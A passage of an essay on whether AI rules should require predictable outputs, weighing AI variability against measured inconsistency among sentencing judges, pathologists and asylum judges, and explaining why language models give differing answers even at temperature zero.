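# Should AI rules demand predictable outputs, when human professionals are unpredictable too?

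## The argument against regulating for predictability

Predictability is a common demand in rules for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems, and one arms control proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict. Many current AI systems do not meet such demands well. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, computes a probability for each possible next word and randomly selects one based on those probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Its developers never wrote out the rules by which it answers, and they often cannot predict how it will respond to a new input.

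Critics of requiring predictable outputs from AI argue that doctors, judges and drivers are unpredictable too. No hospital asks a doctor to prove that she would give the same advice on Monday and on Friday. She has to qualify before she practises, and if she harms someone she may face a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing or the loss of her licence. The critics ask why a machine that does part of her job should face a harder test.

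Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Professionals given like cases decide differently.
2. Society licenses them anyway, and holds them to account when they cause harm.
3. The outputs of AI systems vary in a comparable way.
4. Variation that society accepts in people is no ground for restricting a machine that does the same work.

Therefore rules for AI should target harm and settle who answers for it, and should leave predictability alone.

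Premises 1 and 3 are factual, and researchers have collected data on both by studying sentencing judges and by repeatedly asking language models the same question. Premise 2 is factual as a description of the professions, but whether the arrangement is a good one is a policy question. Premise 4 is a claim about fairness. The conclusion is a policy recommendation that also depends on accountability being able to work without predictability, which the premises do not establish.

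Premise 3 depends heavily on the word "comparable". A hundred doctors who each get one case in a hundred wrong will mostly get different cases wrong. One model with the same error rate, installed in a hundred hospitals, may get the same case wrong in all of them. This is called correlated error, where many decisions go wrong together because they share a cause. The danger may therefore differ even when the average error rate is the same.

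### Four meanings of "predictable"

A hospital doctor might enter a patient's age, weight and kidney function into a model that recommends a drug dose in milligrams. People who call such a model predictable could mean any of four properties.

The first is repeatability, which means that the same input always gives the same output. If a doctor enters one patient's record five times, the model recommends 5 mg each time. Stability means that changes which should not matter do not change the answer. The dose stays at 5 mg whether the doctor gives the patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and whether they type "poor kidney function" or "renal impairment". A system has a known failure rate when someone has measured how often its outputs are wrong in the conditions of use, even if single outputs vary. A panel of pharmacists might, for example, reject 12 of every 1,000 recommendations from the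 dosing model. Bounded behaviour means that the system can be relied on never to do certain things. For example, a few lines of ordinary code might block any recommendation above 10 mg.

A model can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose an error in the training data has shifted a decimal point, and the model recommends 50 mg to every patient who needs 5. It is perfectly repeatable and probably stable, and testing would show a failure rate of 100 percent. A second model's recommendation varies between 4.9 and 5.1 mg from one run to the next, so it is not repeatable, but it harms nobody. A third always gives the same answer to the same wording but changes the dose if the nurse adds a comma, so it is repeatable but unstable. The 10 mg limit rules out the worst overdoses but leaves open how often the model recommends 10 mg to someone who needs 2.

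An AI agent's consistency can be measured separately from its accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for such agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. To score outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times, takes the share of successes *p*, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over all tasks. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten on every task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the team wanted reliability measures that were separate from accuracy. Their measure of stability under rewording divides the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so an agent that is equally bad at both gets full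 marks.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in yet another sense, to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its results. When the dosing model reports 80 percent confidence, it should be right in about 80 percent of those cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word the same way. Predictability in this sense breaks the known failure rate down by reported confidence, which would help a doctor see which recommendations to check.

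A failure rate alone can mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the severity of agents' failures is often "heavy-tailed", with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Twelve bad recommendations in 1,000 could be twelve slightly low doses, or eleven slightly low doses and a fatal one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1. They keep that score out of their overall reliability average because high scores on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

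Predictability is also different from foreseeability, the legal test of whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. An overdose is a foreseeable harm from a dosing model, even though nobody could have named the patient or the day. A system can therefore lack all four of the properties above and still cause foreseeable harm. Even a perfectly repeatable model may cause unforeseeable harm, such as a reaction with a new drug that no one had reason to suspect.

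### What a rule can aim at

A lawmaker worried about wrong doses could use several kinds of rule. A design standard governs how the dosing model is built, and might require it to run with its deliberate randomness switched off or to include the 10 mg limit. A performance standard sets a result, such as no more than 5 unacceptable doses per 1,000 on an agreed test, and leaves the method to the manufacturer. Management-based regulation requires the manufacturer to have a process for finding hazards, testing for them, recording the results and fixing problems, and the regulator inspects that process. Liability rules determine who pays for harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, divides the liability options into ordinary lawsuits, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and funds that compensate victims regardless of fault.

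*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed standards, and favours management-based regulation instead. One of its examples is a ban on the use of racial variables. A model can still learn to discriminate from variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes, and a blunt ban may also keep developers from finding the problem. The paper does accept performance tests for narrow tasks, noting that an AI-assisted braking system can reasonably face the same test as any other braking system.

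The dosing model resembles the brake, but a general chatbot that a doctor asks about a dose does not, because no one can list everything else people will ask it. How far a regulator can insist on a known failure rate depends heavily on which kind of system it is regulating.

The argument's conclusion, "target harm, not predictability," is ambiguous because predictability can mean either repeatability or a limit on the failure rate. A demand for repeatability is usually a design standard, and critics have a strong case against it because it has no fixed connection with harm. A limit on the failure rate is a performance standard. If the failures it counts are dangerous doses, it is already a rule about harm, so regulators don't have to choose between the two.

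Regulators of dangerous technologies often ask for evidence in the form of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one product of assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptable before and during its use. A very small safety case for the dosing model, with invented figures, could look like this:

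- Claim: in this hospital, where a pharmacist approves every dose, the model will lead to a dangerous overdose in fewer than 1 in 5,000 adult patients.
- Argument: an overdose reaches a patient only if the model recommends it and the pharmacist lets it through, so the risk is the rate of the first multiplied by the chance of the second.
- Evidence: on 3,000 past cases the model recommended no dangerous dose, and in a trial pharmacists caught nine in ten of the dangerous doses that testers had planted.

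With zero failures in 3,000 cases, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. If pharmacists miss one in ten of those failures, the rate of uncaught failures is below roughly 1 in 10,000, which leaves some margin for error in the pharmacists' trial.

A reviewer can now raise specific objections. Pharmacists may catch planted blunders more easily than the model's own mistakes, which could look plausible. The 3,000 past patients may have included very few with failing kidneys. If the supplier updates the model next month, the test results will describe a product the hospital no longer uses.

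Repeatability is not part of the claim. If the model's answers vary, testers have to run each past case several times, which costs money but is possible in principle. Stability matters more, because doctors' wording will differ from the wording in the test records. The claim depends almost entirely on the known failure rate. Adding the 10 mg limit would let the hospital replace part of the statistics with something an engineer can confirm by reading a few lines of code.

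### The case for regulating uses and consequences

The idea that rules should follow outcomes has serious precedent. In *Why regulating AI can be surprisingly straightforward, when teamed with eternal vigilance*, Tongia begins by observing that the outcomes of AI are "unknown even to its creators". He compares AI to knives, which the law handles by regulating their users and uses. He asks for traceability, testability and liability, but explicitly not for explainability. Testability, though, already involves something close to a known failure rate.

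*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and two co-authors, 2025) gives a more detailed version of this argument. It defines predictive AI as a model trained for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. Generative AI learns from a broad exercise, such as filling in missing words, and users then apply it to tasks that its developers never specified. An evaluator of a predictive model knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and a second evaluator can reproduce the result. None of this is true of generative models. Legislators who still want to regulate the model itself tend to fall back on what they can count, such as the computing power used to train it, which is a poor measure of harm.

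Wang and Barocas illustrate the danger with European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and, on some accounts, equal or greater risks. So regulators should generally target applications and consequences. Technical criteria are justified only if a technology-neutral rule is demonstrably impractical, the technology itself poses a severe and plausible risk, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms.

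This gives critics of predictability rules some support, but less than it first seems. Wang and Barocas distrust technical criteria such as computing power and benchmark scores for a model in isolation. They want regulators to look at applications and their consequences, and a requirement to test a dosing tool for dangerous doses in the hospital that will use it does that.

Wang and Barocas's discussion of liability also raises a problem for the accountability half of the argument. Foreseeability is a basic limit on legal liability, and the developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee most of what people do with it. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and Barocas do not conclude that developers should escape liability, since developers keep considerable control over what they release. But a regime that relied on lawsuits alone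 could leave no one liable for harms that nobody predicted.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, reaches a similar policy from economics. She builds on Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty, they cannot assign probabilities, and with general-purpose AI they may not even be able to list the outcomes. Most AI regulation borrows its methods from risk management, and Howell argues that these methods cannot prevent harm from outcomes that no one could have known in advance.

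*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank where Howell is a fellow, sets out the reasoning. Managing a harm requires defining it, detecting it, and designing an instrument that prevents or softens it. The instrument has to work, raise few false alarms, miss few real cases, and cost less than the harm. The harms of language models can't be defined in advance, because people use the models for purposes their developers never considered. Howell therefore accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses, together with redress and insurance.

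In the interview *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss the early rule that a man with a flag should walk ahead of every motor car. Howell thinks the rule managed the wrong danger. Lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, and pedestrians learned to watch the man and ignore the car. The rule is a good example of a safeguard designed for the previous technology. Her numerical evidence is weaker. She cites 123 harmful AI incidents that Stanford researchers tracked in 2023, a tiny number compared with the volume of use, but that count leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed.

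Insurance may be a sensible way to handle AI harms, but it creates a demand for known failure rates. An insurer needs some idea of how often things go wrong to set a premium. Without one, it would refuse cover, charge a great deal, or insist on testing first.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He imagines scientists telling a regulator that a new technology carries a substantial risk of enormous harm, which they cannot quantify precisely. He argues that the difficulty of quantifying the risk is no reason for policymakers to leave it alone. AEI's post also allows for intervention against a possible catastrophe once "waiting and learning" stops being prudent, so the remaining dispute is about when that point arrives. This dispute hardly arises for a dosing model, whose bad outcomes are few and easy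 to list.

### The double-standard dispute

Premise 4, about fairness, resembles a philosophical argument about transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge or a loan officer can give reasons, but those reasons often fail to match the process that produced the decision, and nobody demands to examine that process in the brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that machines, too, should normally only have to give the kind of practical reasons people give. Young (2022) reports a similar diagnosis by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues: people wrongly believe that they understand how other people decide, so only the algorithm seems like a black box to them.

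A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, argues that the equal standard has a practical advantage. If a public agency must explain an AI-supported decision exactly as it would any other, it stays fully responsible for that decision.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stabilising software relied heavily on one sensor. When the sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. One can describe this in the language of reasons, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend: the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. The description is accurate and useless. To learn what went wrong, investigators had to look at the design, and a different design would have survived the loss of one sensor. (The software,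 incidentally, seems to have done just what its design dictated. Repeatability was no protection.)

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can change the design of an algorithm far more easily than the wiring of a brain. This control gives people more responsibility for what the algorithm does, so they should hold machines to higher standards by default. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that other considerations can override this default, for instance when strict standards would block a valuable but opaque system.

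The argument applies to predictability with little change. A software company can add the 10 mg limit in an afternoon, whereas no medical school can make it impossible for a doctor to write down ten times the right dose. If a safeguard is easy to add, the fact that doctors lack it is a poor reason to leave it out of the tool. If the safeguard would ruin the tool, premise 4 becomes somewhat more persuasive.

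Hill gives a different argument against the comparison in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that the two are opaque in different ways. Human decision processes evolved slowly and are similar across people, and long experience has shown what kinds of mistake they lead to. A doctor who misjudges a dose, for example, usually misses by an amount that a pharmacist has seen before. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes may produce errors of a kind no human would make. Part of Hill's case rests on fears that AI could destroy humanity, which many readers will not share, but his main argument does not depend on them.

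This argument is about predictability, whatever its title, and it bears directly on premise 3. Two decision-makers can vary by the same amount and still differ in how well anyone knows what kinds of errors they make. Rabanser and colleagues take a similar view from safety engineering. They would accept more frequent failures if engineers knew in advance what form those failures would take. Hill's claim about AI is empirical, however, and testing can weaken it, because the difference in a particular dosing model's origins matters less as more is known about how that model fails.

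### What risk regulation does that lawsuits cannot

The argument's conclusion relies on accountability after the fact, so it matters how much lawsuits can achieve. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) explains why scholars and lawmakers have turned to risk regulation, which tries to prevent or reduce harm before it happens, usually across a whole system. Someone who sues over an AI decision has to show what caused the injury, but the system may be opaque both technically and legally. Its programmers may not have foreseen the harm, and experts are expensive. Many harms are also too small, delayed or widely spread to give anyone much reason to sue. A rule that applies in advance avoids disputes over causation and foreseeability, and it can change a design for everyone at once.

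One of Kaminski's examples shows the gap. American health systems and insurers used an algorithm to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, with past health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm identified fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have. A patient it passed over would have had little way of knowing there were grounds to sue. Researchers found the error by examining the algorithm's results across many patients.

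Something similar could happen with the dosing model. If it recommended slightly low doses for a few thousand patients, some would recover more slowly, and no individual patient could prove why. Only measuring the failure rate would reveal the pattern.

Kaminski's survey of regulatory tools also suggests a different reading of premise 2. She classes licensing as a precautionary tool, based on the idea that a technology should stay out of use until someone has shown it to be safe enough. Doctors likewise must pass exams and train under supervision before they can practise alone, and they can still be sued afterwards. So anyone who wants AI treated like professionals is asking for checks in advance as well as liability afterwards.

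Kaminski has reservations about relying on risk regulation alone. It tends to be based on the assumption that the technology will be used and only needs fixing, and it works badly for harms that are hard to quantify. It is also hard to write well because everyone can predict that AI systems will fail, but often not how, which is close to Howell's complaint. It typically doesn't compensate people who are injured, so the patient who received the wrong dose still needs someone to sue or a fund to claim from.

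## Sentencing judges: when the law tried to make people consistent

The argument against requiring AI outputs to be predictable starts from the claims that professionals decide similar cases differently and that society accepts this. Sentencing in the American federal courts is a good test of both claims. Federal judges once ran an experiment on their own sentencing, and ten years later Congress passed a law meant to reduce the kind of inconsistency they found.

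### Fifty judges and one bank robber

In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentenced the same set of defendants on paper. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports the results. Fifty judges received presentence reports, the files that probation officers write on a defendant's crime and background, five a week for six weeks. The first twenty were real files with altered names and dates, and the organisers picked them to resemble the courts' ordinary work. The study varied only the judge, whereas earlier researchers had compared different judges in different cases and could never be sure whether the judge or the case explained a difference.

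In one file, a man in his early twenties had pleaded guilty to robbing a bank. He had three earlier convictions and faced more bank robbery charges. The law allowed up to 20 years. Forty-eight judges returned usable sentences, which ranged from 5 years to 18. Twelve judges gave him 15 years or more, and seven gave him 5. The range was wider in a case of extortionate lending, from 3 years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

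The experiment had weaknesses, which Partridge and Eldridge discuss at length. No real person went to prison, so the judges probably took less care than usual, which may have exaggerated the spread. But the spread was about the same when the analysis covered only experienced judges and familiar offences. Parole also reduced the differences in practice. Depending on the judge, the extortionate lender would have become eligible for release after as little as one year or as much as six years and eight months. The bank robber's range of 5 to 18 years comes from one man's file, so it is not the range for bank robbery in general.

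Consistent differences in harshness between judges explain little of this spread. When Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in thirteen of the cases, only three of the fifty were consistently at one end. Most had average ranks close to the middle, and nearly all of those judges had been among the ten harshest in at least one case and the ten most lenient in another. Each judge may well have had a coherent philosophy of sentencing, but there were many such philosophies. A defendant therefore could not have predicted the sentence before being assigned a judge, though a lawyer who knew the judge could perhaps have made a decent guess.

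### How variation adds to error

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book about this kind of problem and called it *Noise*, their word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Kahneman, in *The easiest way to understand noise is by thinking about measurements*, compares it to measuring a line several times with a very fine ruler and getting slightly different lengths. The book's central equation is an old one from statistics:

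mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared errors, where each error is the difference between a judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter.

In the bank robber's case, for example, the 48 sentences average 125 months, with a standard deviation of 43. If the right sentence was 120 months, the judges' bias is only about 5 months, which adds 26 to the mean squared error, while noise adds about 1,870. Nearly all of the error then comes from the judges' disagreement. If the right sentence was 84 months, bias rises to 41 months and adds about 1,690, but noise still adds about 1,870. So a reformer can measure noise, and try to reduce it, without first deciding what the right sentence is.

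Squaring the errors is a choice, and it makes large errors count for far more than small ones. That seems reasonable for prison terms. The errors certainly don't cancel out, because a man who serves 18 years is no better off if another judge would have given him 5. Someone who thinks that no single sentence is right, and so there is no error to calculate, would still have to explain why the sentence should differ by 13 years depending on the judge.

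*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the book's three types of noise. Level noise is variation in people's average judgments, as when one judge is harsher on average than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

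An invented example shows how they combine. Judge Adams would typically give a certain robber 140 months and a certain forger 20. Judge Brown would give the same robber 100 months and the same forger 28.

- Adams averages 80 months and Brown 64, so each is 8 months from their joint average of 72. Level noise is 8.
- If that were the only difference, the robber would get 128 months from Adams and 112 from Brown. The actual sentences are each 12 months further out. For the forger, too, each judge is 12 months away from what their general severity would suggest. Pattern noise is 12.
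- Suppose each judge's sentences also vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 months. Occasion noise is 6.

The squares add up to 64 + 144 + 36 = 244, so total noise is a little under 16 months. Telling Adams to be more lenient in general could remove at most 64 of the 244.

The Second Circuit judges seem to have had the same problem on a larger scale, since few of them were reliably harsh or lenient. But each judge saw each file only once, so the study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. The distinction matters for comparisons with machines because occasion noise is the human counterpart of a machine's lack of repeatability.

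### What Congress did about it

Judge Marvin Frankel, who chaired the group that organised the experiment, had already called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes those powers as "virtually unreviewable". Sentencing judges were both unpredictable and accountable to almost nobody, which is a problem for the critics' argument that society tolerates unpredictable professionals because it can hold them to account.

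Stronger appeals might not have helped much, either. The robber's 5 years and his 18 years were both lawful, and a judge could have written a respectable defence of each. The fault appears only when someone compares the two, which rarely happens in ordinary litigation. People inside a noisy system often don't notice the noise. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that he was struck by how much insurance underwriters differed when judging exactly the same thing, and even more by how little anyone knew about these differences.

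The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 was sponsored by an unusual pair, the liberal Edward Kennedy and the conservative Strom Thurmond. Both sides wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also thought judges were too soft. The Act created a Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines centre on a grid of 258 boxes, each giving a range in months based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. The top of the range can be no more than 25 percent above the bottom, so a judge whose box started at 100 months could go up to 125. The 1974 judges' sentences for one man had ranged from 60 to 216 months. Judges could leave the range only in limited circumstances, for example when a prosecutor agreed that the defendant had given substantial help in convicting others.

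Many judges hated the Act, and more than a hundred district courts struck it down, according to *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, before the Supreme Court upheld the commission in 1989.

To find out whether the guidelines worked, Anderson and colleagues compared judges in courthouses that assign cases at random, as many do. Over enough cases, each judge in a courthouse gets a similar mix of defendants, so a lasting difference between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. In 1986–87 the expected gap between two typical judges was 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 it was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell faster than the months because sentences were getting longer. A second study, by Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, found that the identity of the judge accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent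 ten years later.

This improvement is real but modest. Anderson and colleagues looked at the sentences judges announced and did not try to measure parole, which had already narrowed some of the old differences in time served. Comparing averages also mostly captures level noise. A judge who is severe with drug dealers and gentle with fraudsters looks ordinary on average, and the 1974 experiment suggests that most of the disagreement was of this kind. The guidelines may therefore have reduced noise by more than the headline figures show, because the grid also restricts how a judge responds to each case.

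Prosecutors also kept their discretion over charges, and the sentencing grid for judges did not limit it. One prosecutor might bring a charge with a mandatory minimum of ten years where another would bring one that led to five.

### After *Booker*

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that increased sentences. To fix this, it made the guidelines advisory. Further rulings in 2007 told appeals courts to defer more to judges who sentenced outside the range.

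Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked more than 600,000 federal defendants to their judges and again relied on random assignment. A defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months before *Booker* and an extra 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings. Yang attributes part of the disparity to prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums. She also describes an earlier study of ten Boston judges, in which Ryan Scott found that the gap between harsh and lenient judges had grown to more than two years in cases without a mandatory minimum.

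The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges' sentences with the average for their city in 30 cities. It found that differences between judges grew more slowly after 2011 but persisted, even within the same courthouse. The spread between judges had widened in 25 of the 30 cities, according to VICE News' *Federal judges are giving out shorter sentences in 30 cities*. Law360 reports that disparity shrank in Oklahoma City.

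The binding rules narrowed the differences between judges, and the differences grew again when the rules stopped being binding. Drug laws and charging practices changed over the same years, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the timing is consistent with the rules having had an effect. It is hard to think of another profession where anyone has measured the effects of both imposing a consistency rule and later relaxing it.

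### Consistency against individual justice

The main objection to the guidelines is that they achieved consistency by treating different people as if they were the same. Anderson and colleagues call this possibility "unwarranted uniformity". In 1987, Stephen Trott, then a senior Justice Department official, urged the commission to leave judges very little discretion. Seven years later, having seen the result as a judge, he wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease". His colleagues mostly agreed. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges that Yang cites, 75 percent said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one.

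Meixner (2026), in *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, objects that the guidelines covered nearly every aspect of the crime but almost nothing about the person who committed it. For years, a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness was not supposed to count in most cases. In 2025 the commission deleted all of its guidance on defendants' backgrounds. Judges may now give these factors whatever weight they like, and Meixner thinks this brings back the lawlessness that reformers complained about fifty years ago.

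Frankel replied that individualised justice is in basic conflict with equality and consistency, which concedes a lot to the other side. The 1974 data support a better reply. All the judges read the same file on the same bank robber, so the thirteen-year spread came from differences between the judges, not from attention to the robber's circumstances. Removing that kind of variation doesn't weaken a defendant's claim to be treated as a person.

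A crude rule can still do harm, and the error equation shows when it does. Suppose a guideline ignores childhood trauma, so every defendant with such a history gets exactly 12 months too many. There is no noise, so the mean squared error is 12², or 144. Judges who take trauma into account, get the sentence right on average and vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 months have an error of 100, which is lower than the rule's. But if their standard deviation is 43 months, as it was for the bank robber, their error is about 1,850, far higher than the rule's. How much discretion is worth keeping therefore depends on how noisy the judges are, which someone has to measure.

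The guideline's mistake is also a correlated error, because it affects every defendant with the same history. But scattered mistakes by inconsistent judges are no less harmful to the defendants who suffer them, and a mistake in the guidelines is at least written down, where critics can find it and the commission can amend it.

### Biopsies and asylum claims

Judges might be a special case, since people disagree about what punishment is for. That explanation works less well for pathologists, who are all trying to name the same disease. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 pathologists in eight American states to read 60 slides each. The researchers then compared the 6,900 diagnoses with those that a panel of three experts had agreed on after discussion.

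| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 48% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% |

Overall agreement was 75 percent. Agreement is probably higher in ordinary practice, because the study deliberately included many difficult cases, and the pathologists had only one slide per patient and couldn't consult colleagues. The panel whose diagnoses served as the standard could also be wrong. Its members agreed unanimously on only 75 percent of the cases before discussing them, and there is no evidence that their diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than anyone else's.

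Some of this is occasion noise. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a test in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They gave the same diagnosis for 92 percent of invasive cancers but only 53 percent of atypia cases.

The disagreement is concentrated in borderline cases, and pathologists can partly tell which ones those are. They agreed with the panel 82 percent of the time when they did not want a second opinion, and 63 percent when they did. This is a crude version of what Rabanser and colleagues ask of AI agents, which is that stated confidence should track results, and a hospital can act on it. Elmore and colleagues suggest that patients with a diagnosis of atypia may want a formal second opinion before they start preventive drugs or have surgery.

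Asylum decisions are much less consistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions from every level of the American asylum system, including 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another. In one regional asylum office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from zero to 68 percent, depending on the officer.

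The applicants had different stories, so this evidence is less clean than evidence from fifty judges reading one file. But clerks assigned the cases at random, and the judges heard large numbers of them. Luck in the caseload could explain a gap of a few points, but hardly one of 83. Some asylum judges really are lenient and others harsh, which is level noise on a scale that the Second Circuit judges did not show. A later analysis, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, found that the differences between judges were growing.

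### How far society accepts it

The critics are right that professionals decide similar cases differently, and they could have made the point more strongly. They are also right that society licenses these professionals anyway. No one proposed closing the courts or the pathology laboratories. But society can license people without being content with how much their decisions vary, and the people who measured the variation generally wanted less of it.

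The remedies differ in how much discretion they take away. Congress imposed a binding sentencing grid. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject enforced quotas for asylum grants and recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* reports that thirteen members of Britain's national coordinating committee for breast pathology each read the same ten difficult biopsies, then met twice to discuss them. Airlines go further and train pilots to follow common procedures.

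The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky makes the best case for simply accepting variation. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes his reply to *Refugee Roulette*, in which he argues that people sometimes have to live with unequal outcomes and warns against drastic remedies. The history of the sentencing guidelines gives him some support, since they had serious drawbacks and the Supreme Court eventually ruled that their binding form was unconstitutional. But that ruling was about a defendant's right to a jury, and most judges' complaints were about fitting the sentence to the person. Neither is a reason to value the noise itself. A critic who wants the same tolerance for a drug-dosing model has to name something comparable that patients would lose if the model became more consistent.

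## Language models given the same question repeatedly

Judges differ from one another in the sentences they give, and pathologists sometimes contradict their own earlier diagnoses. The critics' third premise is that AI outputs vary in a comparable way. Researchers can test this more easily on a language model than on a judge, because they can ask the model the same question a thousand times and it keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

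### Why the answers vary

A language model builds its answer from tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, so one different word early in an answer can lead to a different conclusion.

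A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model is about to write either "affirm" or "reverse", with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 the probabilities become 60 and 40 percent, and at 0.5 they become 84 and 16. At 0 the software takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, so the model should write "affirm" every time.

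In practice, models often give different answers even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, and 3.4 is lost. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals. A language model does a vast amount of addition for every token, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

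Thinking Machines argues that a model's answer can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose processors work in parallel and can finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation because the calculations a model performs when answering give exactly the same result if the server repeats them under the same conditions.

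The company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the instruction "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the repeatable version took 42, though the company had not put much work into making it fast.

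Repeatability is achievable with trade-offs, so a regulator could demand it, but it would not make a model's answers more accurate or stable. A model whose most likely answer is wrong would give that answer every time, and a reworded question is still a new input that could get a different answer.

### Repeated legal and medical questions

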